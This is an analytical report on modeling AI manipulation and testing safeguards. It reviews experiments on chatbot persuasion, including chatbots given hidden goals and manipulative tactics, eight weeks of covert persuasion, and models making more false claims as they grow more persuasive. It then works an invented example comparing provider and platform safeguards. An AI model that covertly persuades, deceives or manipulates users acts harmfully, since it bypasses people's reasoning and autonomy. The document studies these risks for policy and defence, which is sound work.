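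Some governments have used these methods for planning. According to Lempert and colleagues, flood managers in New Zealand and the Netherlands used adaptive pathways, and Costa Rica used RDM to evaluate its national commitments under the Paris climate agreement.

### Do people decide better?

Nobody repeated the Colorado study with conventional forecasts to see whether participants would have chosen differently, but laboratory experiments can make that comparison. In 2017, Gong and colleagues asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several conflicting goals. Their decision tool presented the uncertainty as scenarios to some participants and as a forecast to others. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that performed well across the range of futures. The difference seemed to come mainly from the scenario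 group's attention to the worst cases.

So the way analysts present uncertainty can change what people choose. The change is an improvement only if the robust strategy was the right one, which supporters of expected value would question. A tool that made people too worried about unlikely disasters could produce the same result.

Work with real planners is more realistic but harder to interpret. Uncertain Futures describes a 2008 project by Groves and colleagues on a regional water plan. In a series of workshops, they designed a simulation and tried to make decision makers more aware of climate risk. Even if the workshops raised awareness, nobody could tell whether they made the water supply more reliable without comparing the region to a similar one that had no workshops.

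### The work of building a model

The Colorado study took nearly three years, even though the bureau already had a simulation. Starting without one is harder, because someone must first turn people's descriptions of the problem into a quantitative model, a process Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) call "complex and time-consuming". People use ambiguous everyday language, leave things out and disagree about what matters, while the model needs consistent equations.

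A regulator who wanted to study AI manipulation would be in this position. Water planners are also helped by physics, because water that leaves one reservoir has to end up somewhere. No similar law constrains how opinions spread, so the regulator's analysts would probably need several rival models where the bureau needed only one.

### Proposals for AI policy

People have suggested using these methods for AI governance since at least 2023. A proposal from that year starts with an agent-based model in which AI developers, regulators and users are separate agents. Analysts would find the futures in which things go badly, use an evolutionary algorithm to search for combinations of policies that do well in those futures, and then retest those policies in tens of thousands of others. The proposal sketches how this might work for fairness and existential risk but doesn't include a working model.

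A 2026 proposal for a consultancy or a shared open-source model for AI policy think tanks reported finding no computational exploratory modeling in the field. It also warned that if several think tanks test their plans on the same model, they will miss the same things, and their plans may all fail at once.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on RDM to propose a registry instead of a simulation. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would then look for gaps and overlaps in the plans before a crisis.

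Mengesha thinks current company policies fail to cover some scenarios, including serious psychological harm to vulnerable people who use an AI model for a long time. This resembles the case of the manipulative companion chatbot. The registry could show that nobody had a plan for it. If somebody did, evidence or a model would still be needed to find out whether the plan would work.

### Two billion combinations of policies

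Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) carried out a large computation for *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. They studied three harms from generative AI in the media, including political manipulation. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation, such as giving social media users more control over their newsfeeds and teaching digital literacy in schools. A policy can include or omit each measure, so there are 2^31 possible policies, or just over 2 billion.

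That is far too many to test one by one, so they used a genetic algorithm to search for policies with a high value of

α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

where α, β and γ are weights that the user chooses. They obtained the three scores as follows:

- **Harm reduction:** A language model rewrites a short story about the harm as if the policy were in force. A model trained to match ratings by members of the public then scores both versions, from 1 to 5, for how severe the harm is and how many people it affects. The drop in severity gets a weight of 0.65 and the drop in the number of people 0.35. The result is an average over three stories, all set in the United States about five years in the future.
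- **Cost:** The authors rate each measure from 1 (manageable within existing budgets) to 3 (requires substantial new funding or a major change), with a 4 for measures that aren't viable.
- **Public support:** Members of the public rate how high a priority each measure is and how much they agree with it, and the two ratings are multiplied together.

For example, if a policy lowered the severity score from 4 to 3 and the other score from 4 to 3.5, the harm reduction would be 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.83.

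The algorithm selected only a few cheap and popular measures when the weights were equal, but a much larger and more varied set when harm reduction had more weight. People who disagree about AI policy may therefore disagree mainly about how much cost is acceptable.

The harm scores are much weaker evidence. If the language model writes a story in which digital literacy lessons work, the lessons get a good score, whether or not they would work in a real school. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they measure perceived rather than actual harm, and they recommend the method only for choosing which policies to evaluate properly.

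Their study also differs from RDM in what it varies. It explores an enormous number of levers (L) and several ways of weighing the outcomes (M), but only three fixed scenarios for the uncertain factors (X). It never varies reach, effect or persistence, so its results can't show the conditions in which a policy would fail.

### Rating government capabilities by hand

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues varied the futures they considered, but without a simulation. They considered four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For each threat, they defined three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and chose a scenario for each of the eight combinations.

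They did this to avoid a bias in an earlier list of US government planning scenarios. Twelve of its 15 scenarios involved terrorism, so the list of capabilities that planners derived from it also leaned heavily toward terrorism.

The researchers then judged whether government capabilities, such as containing an AI model already in use, would help in each scenario. They ranked the capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each met a given standard, a form of satisficing. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every standard. The exception was a standard that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis. Mobilizing institutions met it in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model in use met it in 32%, the highest share.

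In this small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they put little weight on the exact ranking. They also left out manipulation. A similar exercise for manipulation would take few resources and could show which safeguards nobody is ready to use, but it would depend entirely on the raters' judgment of what works.

So the claim that nobody has done computational exploratory modeling for AI governance still seems roughly right. Barnett and colleagues ran a large computation but kept the futures fixed. Mengesha and colleagues did vary the futures, but they didn't compute what would happen in them.

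Research on misinformation is a closer model for part of the problem. In 2022, Bak-Coleman and colleagues fitted a simulation of how false stories spread to 10.5 million tweets about the 2020 US election. They used it to test measures such as removing posts and suspending accounts. Common measures were unlikely to work well alone, but a combination substantially reduced the simulated spread. Because the simulation was fitted to data, it is better evidence than one based only on assumptions, at least for Twitter in 2020. But the study measured how far posts spread, not whether anyone believed them, and it didn't cover private conversations with chatbots.

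### Tools that could help

*WhatIf*, the tool in which language models play the simulated people, was tested on evacuations rather than AI policy. Its 12,278 agents represent the crowd at a university graduation ceremony. A language model decides where each person wants to go and why, and conventional software moves them around the map. Users can change an announcement or block an exit and watch how the crowd reacts.

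Five emergency preparedness professionals tried the tool and found weaknesses in their planning that they hadn't noticed. But they explored a few branches by hand instead of sampling futures systematically. The tool is therefore better suited to suggesting what an RDM study should include than to replacing one. Adapting it to manipulation would also take a lot of work, because the developers would need to replace the map with a network of who talks to whom, and the rules of movement with rules for how people change their minds.

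Pei and colleagues use a language model to speed up model building. From a plain description of a problem, the language model identifies the policies, goals and uncertain factors, and suggests perspectives that the participants may have missed. It then combines everything into one model and writes the code, which runs in the EMA Workbench. People check and correct the output at every step.

The researchers tried this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on the problem of the town and its lake and on a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. Both resulting models were acceptable after a few rounds of corrections. The lake is an easy test, since a standard version of the code is public and may have been in the language model's training data. The electricity market is a better test, because earlier studies had modeled it in different ways and the researchers chose conditions that went against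 the training data. A regulator could probably get a first draft of a manipulation model much faster this way, but would still need experiments to find plausible ranges for effect and persistence.

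## What do experiments show about AI influence, and what do they leave uncertain?

Researchers have repeatedly measured how much one conversation with a persuasive chatbot changes people's opinions. They know much less about how often people have such conversations outside a paid study, and very little about what happens when those people then talk to each other. A model of AI influence needs numbers for all three.

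### One conversation

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk about politics with one of 19 AI models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations averaged nine minutes and covered 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

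Conversations with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, 3.6 less than a conversation with the same model. However, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues report that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

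Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

- Scale: ten times more computing power in a model's initial training added 1.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1).
- Personalization: giving the model information about the participant added 0.4 points (0.2 to 0.6).
- Prompting: telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points (1.8 to 2.8), compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.
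- Post-training, meaning any training after the initial stage: a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies added 2.3 points to open models. It added only 0.6 points to models that companies such as OpenAI had already refined.

Commercial post-training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than scale does. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A regulator therefore can't judge how persuasive a model is from its size, and a routine update could make it more or less persuasive.

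The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to increase the number of factual claims they made and reduce the share that were accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% with other prompts. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling a model to make things up had no such effect. The researchers estimate that an AI with all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

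*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did (3.1 to 6.1), and coaching the debaters didn't close the gap. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, so its advantage seems to come mostly from the number of claims it can fit into a conversation. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied.

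### Manipulation in policy, finance and health

Facts, true or false, did most of the work in these experiments, so they reveal little about a chatbot that plays on guilt or fear. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues studied such tactics in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports Google DeepMind's nine experiments. Their 10,101 participants, in the US, the UK and India, considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two dietary supplements. About a third of them received each of these treatments:

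- A chatbot (Gemini 3 Pro) with a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- The same chatbot with a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and with orders not to deceive anyone.
- No chatbot, only a set of cards with one-sided information.

Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition, investing a bonus payment or giving up part of it for a trial of the supplement. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterward.

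| Domain | Results compared with the one-sided cards |
|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chatbots changed more beliefs and persuaded more people to sign a petition. They did about equally well. |
| Finance | Both chatbots changed more beliefs and persuaded more people to invest their bonus. The manipulative one was better at strengthening beliefs that people already held. |
| Health | The manipulative chatbot reversed more beliefs. The other one strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Neither had a detectable effect on behavior. |

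The results also differed by country on every measure in every domain. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US were often similar. An effect size estimated from UK experiments would probably be wrong for India.

In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies from the chatbot instructed to be manipulative contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% for the chatbot without that instruction. Yet the two had similar effects on participants. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning other groups was associated with more. These are correlations, and a chatbot may resort to guilt mainly when someone is already resisting. Still, a company that halved the number of manipulative replies couldn't assume it had halved the chatbot's influence.

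The weak results for health are not very reassuring. The chatbot was compared with one-sided cards, and the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive. The model's built-in safeguards on health topics may also have made its conversation duller. According to King, Google DeepMind uses these tests to check its models for harmful manipulation, and its safety framework now includes an exploratory threshold for such manipulation.

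### Votes, petitions and donations

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues describe experiments on whether chatbots could change how people planned to vote in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates, then said how they would vote if the election were that day. The table compares people whose AI supported a candidate with people whose AI supported the rival.

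| Election | Candidate the AI supported | Increase in the share planning to vote for that candidate, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| US | Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| US | Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

These figures are larger than the gain one campaign could expect, because the comparison group had also talked to a persuasive AI, one arguing for the other side. Comparing American participants' answers before and after the conversation gives gains of 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. In Canada, Poilievre gained 7.2 points by this measure when the AI could use facts, but only 2.5 when it was told to avoid them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that the chatbots' factual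 claims were not always accurate, especially when the chatbots supported right-wing positions.

American participants also rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, after talking to an AI that supported their own candidate rather than the rival. This effect was largest among people who hadn't already been certain to vote. But people who say they will vote don't always do so, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign.

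In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues describe two experiments in which 14,779 people in the UK could sign a real petition by entering their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes the most weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in one experiment and statistically insignificant in both. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already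 had. A model of AI influence therefore needs separate effects for changing attitudes and for getting supporters to act.

Chatbots can also raise money. In the comparison with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave an average of 21 pence more (17 to 26) than a control group, while professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence.

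### How long the effects last

Most of AI's effect on opinions fades, and much of the fading happens early. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month.

The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human experts. They contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, in most cases close to 10. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was also no longer detectable when participants made a new decision about four and a half months later.

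The follow-up suggests that the effect fades more slowly as time passes, although the two studies used different AI models and participants. A forecast that removes a fixed share of the effect every month could therefore underestimate how much lasts. If 39% remained after one month, such a forecast would leave less than 0.01% after ten months. Because the effect fades, a chatbot that persuades people a week before an election needs a much smaller immediate effect than one that persuades them months earlier to have the same influence on the vote.

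### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Repeated conversations might offset this fading, since many people use the same chatbot every week. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it.

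After four weeks, researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

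The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions vary. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.07). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much.

In the covert version, only a third of the group had come across the subject after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and conversation suggestions to the app, which raised the share to 60% by the end. But basic income still came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a subject with many natural openings and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

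Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Among people who received the message because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier chats offered many openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered few, but their opinions didn't change any more. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably much weaker than a real argument.

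Users also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they sent about as many messages as the control group during the experiment. A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but that would risk driving away more users and attracting auditors' attention.

This is good evidence for Simon's view that an AI's persuasive ability may not produce much real-world influence. It is less relevant to Linch's worry about much more capable future systems. The researchers tested one political issue, gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. A regulator also can't learn much from the result about companion chatbots, whose users may discuss their own fears and relationships every day. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the areas they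 have yet to study.

### Points on a scale are not votes

If a chatbot moves average support for a proposal by 10 points out of 100, it is tempting to conclude that 10% of people changed their vote. But the same average shift can change any number of votes. Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from 0 to 100 and vote for it if their rating is above 50:

- If everyone moves from 30 to 40, no votes change.
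- If everyone moves from 45 to 55, all 100 votes change.
- If ten people move from 0 to 100 and the others stay where they are, ten votes change.

The number of changed votes depends on how many people start near the dividing line and on which people move. In the basic income experiment, the open conversation moved opinions by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about 12% of the scale's range. Velez and colleagues estimate that it would have shifted the vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points (17 to 25). They estimate the effect of the covert persuasion at 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7), an interval that includes zero.

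Even these are answers to a survey question about a single policy. In an election, someone who changed their mind about basic income might still vote for the same candidate because of immigration or abortion, or might not vote at all. An analyst who wants to model votes should start from measured changes in vote choice, such as those Lin and colleagues report, and not treat points on an attitude scale as percentages of voters.

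### Evidence for the other factors

The experiments put useful bounds on how large a conversation's effect is and how long it lasts. The evidence on reach, social spread and competing messages is only indirect, and none of these studies measured displacement.

A chatbot's reach on a subject depends on how many people use it and how often the subject comes up. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos in spring 2026, 4.3% of American adults said they had used Claude in the past week (90% interval 3.4 to 5.4). Velez and colleagues cite figures from Claude's developer, Anthropic, for the last week of September 2026, as the midterm elections approached. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, about 5.75% were about politics and social issues in general, and only about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote. *Mapping America's Political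 Conversations with Claude* similarly reports that users look for information rather than recommendations, and that they look for more of it near elections.

By a rough calculation, reach could be as low as 0.2% of American adults a week. This assumes that a typical user has ten conversations a week and that each is equally likely to be about elections, so that about 5% of users discuss elections in a given week. At the other extreme, reach would be 30% if half of all adults used a chatbot that its owner had secretly instructed to promote a policy, and the message reached 60% of them, as in the basic income experiment. The high figure is 150 times the low one, mainly because the two cases involve different chatbots, periods and kinds of influence, so an analyst should probably model them separately.

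Competing messages could cancel much of an AI's effect. The American gains of 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump would mostly offset each other if every voter heard from both sides and the effects simply added up. But each participant talked to only one of the chatbots, so the experiment can't show whether the effects add up.

Evidence is mixed on whether warnings also help people resist AI persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent and methods reduced its effect by 6.8 points (4.4 to 9.3). In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. But the interval in that experiment allows for a reduction of up to 6.1 points in the AI's effect, so the results may not conflict.

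*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) provides the closest evidence on how AI influence spreads socially. In this experiment, participants listened to a persuasive AI alongside a second AI that played another listener. Participants were more easily persuaded when the second AI changed its mind during the conversation. Before it did, they were less accepting than a control group at the same stage. Other people could therefore strengthen or weaken a chatbot's influence, but an artificial listener doesn't represent a friend or spouse well.

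A small difference in how many others each persuaded person convinces can greatly change the total number persuaded. If each convinces 0.5 others on average, and those people do the same, the total is twice the original number (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2). If each convinces 0.9 others, it is ten times the original number.

The *Science* experiments show that displacement is possible, because a determined propagandist could switch to a small open model. After Hackenburg and colleagues added their system for picking persuasive replies, one such model, of a size that can run on a laptop, was at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The experiments don't show how many people would switch. Ordinary users might even move away from persuasive chatbots, since participants in the basic income experiment became less willing to keep using a chatbot that was trying to persuade them.

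The ranges in the table below are judgments based on this evidence, meant for choosing which futures to test. They are not confidence intervals, and the values inside a range aren't equally likely.

| Uncertain factor | Type of evidence | Best evidence | Range to test | Why the range is so wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one open conversation | Experiments | Lin and colleagues on elections, Velez and colleagues on basic income | 1 to 25 percentage points of stated votes | People change their minds about an unfamiliar policy much more easily than about well-known candidates. Newer models may be more persuasive. |
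| Effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion | One field experiment | Velez and colleagues | −2 to 4 percentage points of stated votes | The experiment covered one issue and restrained instructions, and its interval includes zero. |
| Persistence | Experiments | Follow-ups to the *Science* and *Nature* experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with human experts | 30% to 60% of the effect after one month, 0% to 25% after ten | Few studies follow people for long, and effects on behavior may fade faster than effects on attitudes. |
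| Reach | Indirect | Epoch AI on use, Velez and colleagues on exposure | 0.2% to 30% of adults | It depends on which chatbot is involved, for how long, and whether the subject comes up naturally. |
| Social spread | Indirect | *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* | 0.5 to 2 times the direct effect, with a check at 10 | The only evidence concerns an artificial listener, so the limits are placeholders. |
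| Competing messages | Indirect | Lin and colleagues on opposing chatbots, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* on warnings | 0% to 100% of the effect canceled | No participant in these experiments heard from rival chatbots. |
| Displacement | None that measures it | Hackenburg and colleagues show only that small open models can be persuasive substitutes | 0% to 100% of blocked use | Propagandists and ordinary users have different reasons to switch, and these studies measured neither group. |

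## How would such a study test safeguards against AI manipulation?

Suppose a government expects someone to use AI to push the public toward one side of a political issue. It has to choose safeguards before anyone knows how well the campaign will work. The example below applies the steps of an RDM study to this decision. Its numbers are invented, and it is small enough to check with a calculator.

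### An example with 16 futures

The government is unsure about four factors, each of which can be low or high:

| Uncertain factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Reach (r), the share of adults the campaign reaches | 5% | 40% |
| Effect (e), the share of those adults who change their minds | 2% | 10% |
| Persistence (k), the share of these changes that last | 30% | 90% |
| Displacement (d), the share of blocked use that moves to other AI models | 10% | 80% |

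Two values for each of four factors make 16 futures. Without a safeguard, the lasting shift in opinion, in percentage points, is

H = 100 × r × e × k

If all the factors are high, H is 100 × 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 3.6. The government decides that a policy fails in any future where H stays above 0.5. In a country of 50 million adults, that means more than 250,000 people durably change their minds.

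It compares four policies:

- No safeguard. H stays as it is, and the cost is 0.
- A provider safeguard. The company behind an AI model blocks 80% of the manipulative use, but a share d of the blocked use moves to other models. This multiplies H by 1 − 0.8(1 − d), which is 0.28 if displacement is low and 0.84 if it is high. The cost is 0.1.
- A platform safeguard. Social networks limit the spread of the campaign's messages, whichever model wrote them. This multiplies H by 0.4, and the cost is 0.3.
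- Both safeguards. H is multiplied by both numbers, and the cost is 0.4.

The costs are in the same units as H. A cost of 0.1 means the government considers the safeguard's expense and inconvenience to be as bad as a lasting shift of 0.1 points.

The table shows H under each policy. A dagger marks a failure.

| Reach, effect, persistence | None | Provider, low d | Provider, high d | Platform | Both, low d | Both, high d |
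|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 2%, 30% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 5%, 2%, 90% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 5%, 10%, 30% | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 5%, 10%, 90% | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 40%, 2%, 30% | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 40%, 2%, 90% | 0.72† | 0.20 | 0.60† | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 40%, 10%, 30% | 1.20† | 0.34 | 1.01† | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
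| 40%, 10%, 90% | 3.60† | 1.01† | 3.02† | 1.44† | 0.40 | 1.21† |

Displacement makes no difference to the first and fourth columns of results, so each of their failures counts for two futures. Satisficing looks only at H, while the averages and regrets also include the cost of the policy:

| Policy | Futures passed | Mean of H plus cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 16 | 0.81 | 2.80 |
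| Provider safeguard | 12 of 16 | 0.55 | 1.51 |
| Platform safeguard | 14 of 16 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Both | 15 of 16 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

Equal weights favor the provider safeguard alone. Satisficing and minimax regret both favor using the two safeguards together.

Using both safeguards is the best policy in only two futures, and doing nothing is best in seven. But in those seven, using both leaves the government at most 0.38 worse off than doing nothing. If the government does nothing and the campaign turns out to be strong, it can end up 2.80 worse off than under the best policy.

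The provider safeguard leads only narrowly under equal weights, and a small change in the odds reverses that lead. With the other factors at even odds, using both safeguards gives the lowest average loss if the probability of high reach is above about 57%, and doing nothing is best only if that probability is below about 4%. Using both is also best on average if the probability of high displacement is between about 60% and 73%. Above that range, the platform safeguard alone is best, because the provider safeguard blocks too little to be worth its cost.

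The best choice also depends on the safeguards' costs. If all the costs double, using both safeguards still has the smallest maximum regret, but if they triple, using only the provider safeguard does. So the parties don't need to agree on each safeguard's exact cost, but they do need to know roughly how many points of opinion shift that cost is worth.

### Where each policy fails

All six failures that occur without a safeguard have high reach, but so do two successes. High reach alone therefore describes the failures with 100% coverage and 75% density. Adding high effect to the description raises density to 100% but lowers coverage to 67%. Adding high persistence instead gives the same figures, so an analyst who reported only one of these two boxes would mislead readers about which factor matters.

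The provider safeguard fails in four futures, those where reach is high and at least two of the other three factors are high. A single box can't express that rule. Three different boxes approximate it equally well, each defined by high reach and one other high factor, with 75% coverage and 75% density.

The platform safeguard fails when reach, effect and persistence are all high, regardless of displacement. Used together, the two safeguards fail only when all four factors are high.

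Reach appears in all of these descriptions, partly because its invented range is wide, but research on persuasion also supports the emphasis. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* criticizes the usual focus on how persuasive a message is per person, since its total impact also depends on how many people see it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. They found that campaigns could scale up traditional methods much more easily than chatbot conversations, and concluded that chatbots probably weren't yet a substantial threat to democracy, though the risk would grow as more people used them.

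### Revising the policy

The failure conditions suggest a fifth policy, in which the government starts with the provider safeguard, monitors reach as a signpost, and adds the platform safeguard only if reach is high. If the government could measure reach immediately and at no cost, this adaptive policy would pass 15 futures, the same number as using both safeguards from the start. Its mean loss of 0.46 and largest regret of 0.26 would be lower than those of all four original policies.

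Those results depend heavily on how quickly the platform safeguard starts. If half of the campaign's effect occurs before then, the adaptive policy passes only 13 futures, and its mean loss rises to 0.58, slightly worse than with the provider safeguard alone. Reach can also rise quickly, as when Velez and colleagues nearly doubled exposure to their covert persuasion in three weeks. A serious study would therefore treat the delay in detecting and responding to a campaign as uncertain.

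### Choosing realistic levers

"Provider safeguard" covers many measures, and they don't all work against the same campaigns. The example assumes that the company wants to stop the manipulation. But in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. When the persuasion comes from the company's own model, a filter that the company controls may not help much. The government would have to test a different safeguard, such as outside audits of the model's instructions.

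*LLM-Powered Agent-based Framework for Misinformation and Disinformation Research* (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2024) also lists options for platforms: muting or deleting content, limiting how often accounts can post identical messages, promoting competing narratives, checking facts in real time and adding context to posts. The study could model each as a separate lever with its own strength and cost.

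The example's platform safeguard removes 60% of the opinion shift. The closest published figures come from the simulation of the 2020 US election described by Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*:

| Measure | Reduction in posts spreading misinformation |
|---|---|
| Remove everything on a false story after 30 minutes | 94% |
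| Remove everything on it after four hours | 56% |
| Make the story 10% less viral after four hours | 45% |
| Nudge users so that they share 10% less misinformation | 26% |
| Ban verified accounts involved in three false stories | 13% |
| A modest combination | 53% |
| A more aggressive combination | 63% |

The measures in the first three rows look strong because the simulated platform applies them to every false story. The modest combination makes only 5% of content less viral and removes a fifth of that, alongside nudges and bans. A 60% cut is therefore close to what the aggressive combination achieved. But these figures are reductions in posts. Opinion shift might fall by less than posts do if most people had already seen the message, or by more if people need to see it several times before it affects them.

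Platforms may also enforce their rules poorly. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* compares vaccine-skeptical and vaccine-promoting communities before and after Twitter announced stricter rules, to see whether the rules reduced misinformation. As the title suggests, the findings don't support assuming that an announced rule works. The modeling study should therefore treat the strength of each safeguard as an uncertain factor, with a range that includes almost no effect.

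The example also simplifies by assuming that nobody escapes the platform safeguard. According to *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter*, past interventions caused many users to migrate to alternative platforms. Suppose instead that the platform safeguard blocks 60% of the opinion shift but loses the same share d of its effect to displacement as the provider safeguard does. It then multiplies H by 1 − 0.6(1 − d), which is 0.46 if displacement is low and 0.88 if it is high.

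The two safeguards together now pass 13 futures, still one more than the provider safeguard alone. But their largest regret is 0.39, compared with 0.24 for the provider safeguard, so the provider safeguard is now the better choice under minimax regret. Changing one assumption about how users behave reversed the earlier conclusion, which doubling every cost had not done. Displacement from a platform probably differs from displacement between AI models, because people can't easily take their friends with them when they leave a social network, so a full study would give each its own range.

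### Measuring more than opinion shift

H is a flawed measure of manipulation because it counts all persuasion as harm. Someone who changes their mind after reading sound evidence adds as much to H as someone who falls for a lie. H also excludes failed attempts at manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever a chatbot tries to bypass someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the person's beliefs or behavior change for the worse. To measure process harm, they had a language model check each chatbot reply for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency, and compared its judgments with those of human annotators.

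A study could use the same approach to measure threats to autonomy. For example, if a chatbot talks once with each of 40% of adults and uses a manipulative tactic in 30% of those conversations, 12% of adults encounter manipulation, whether 2% or 10% of people change their minds. A filter that removes appeals to guilt would improve the autonomy measure but, judging by the experiments, might hardly affect H.

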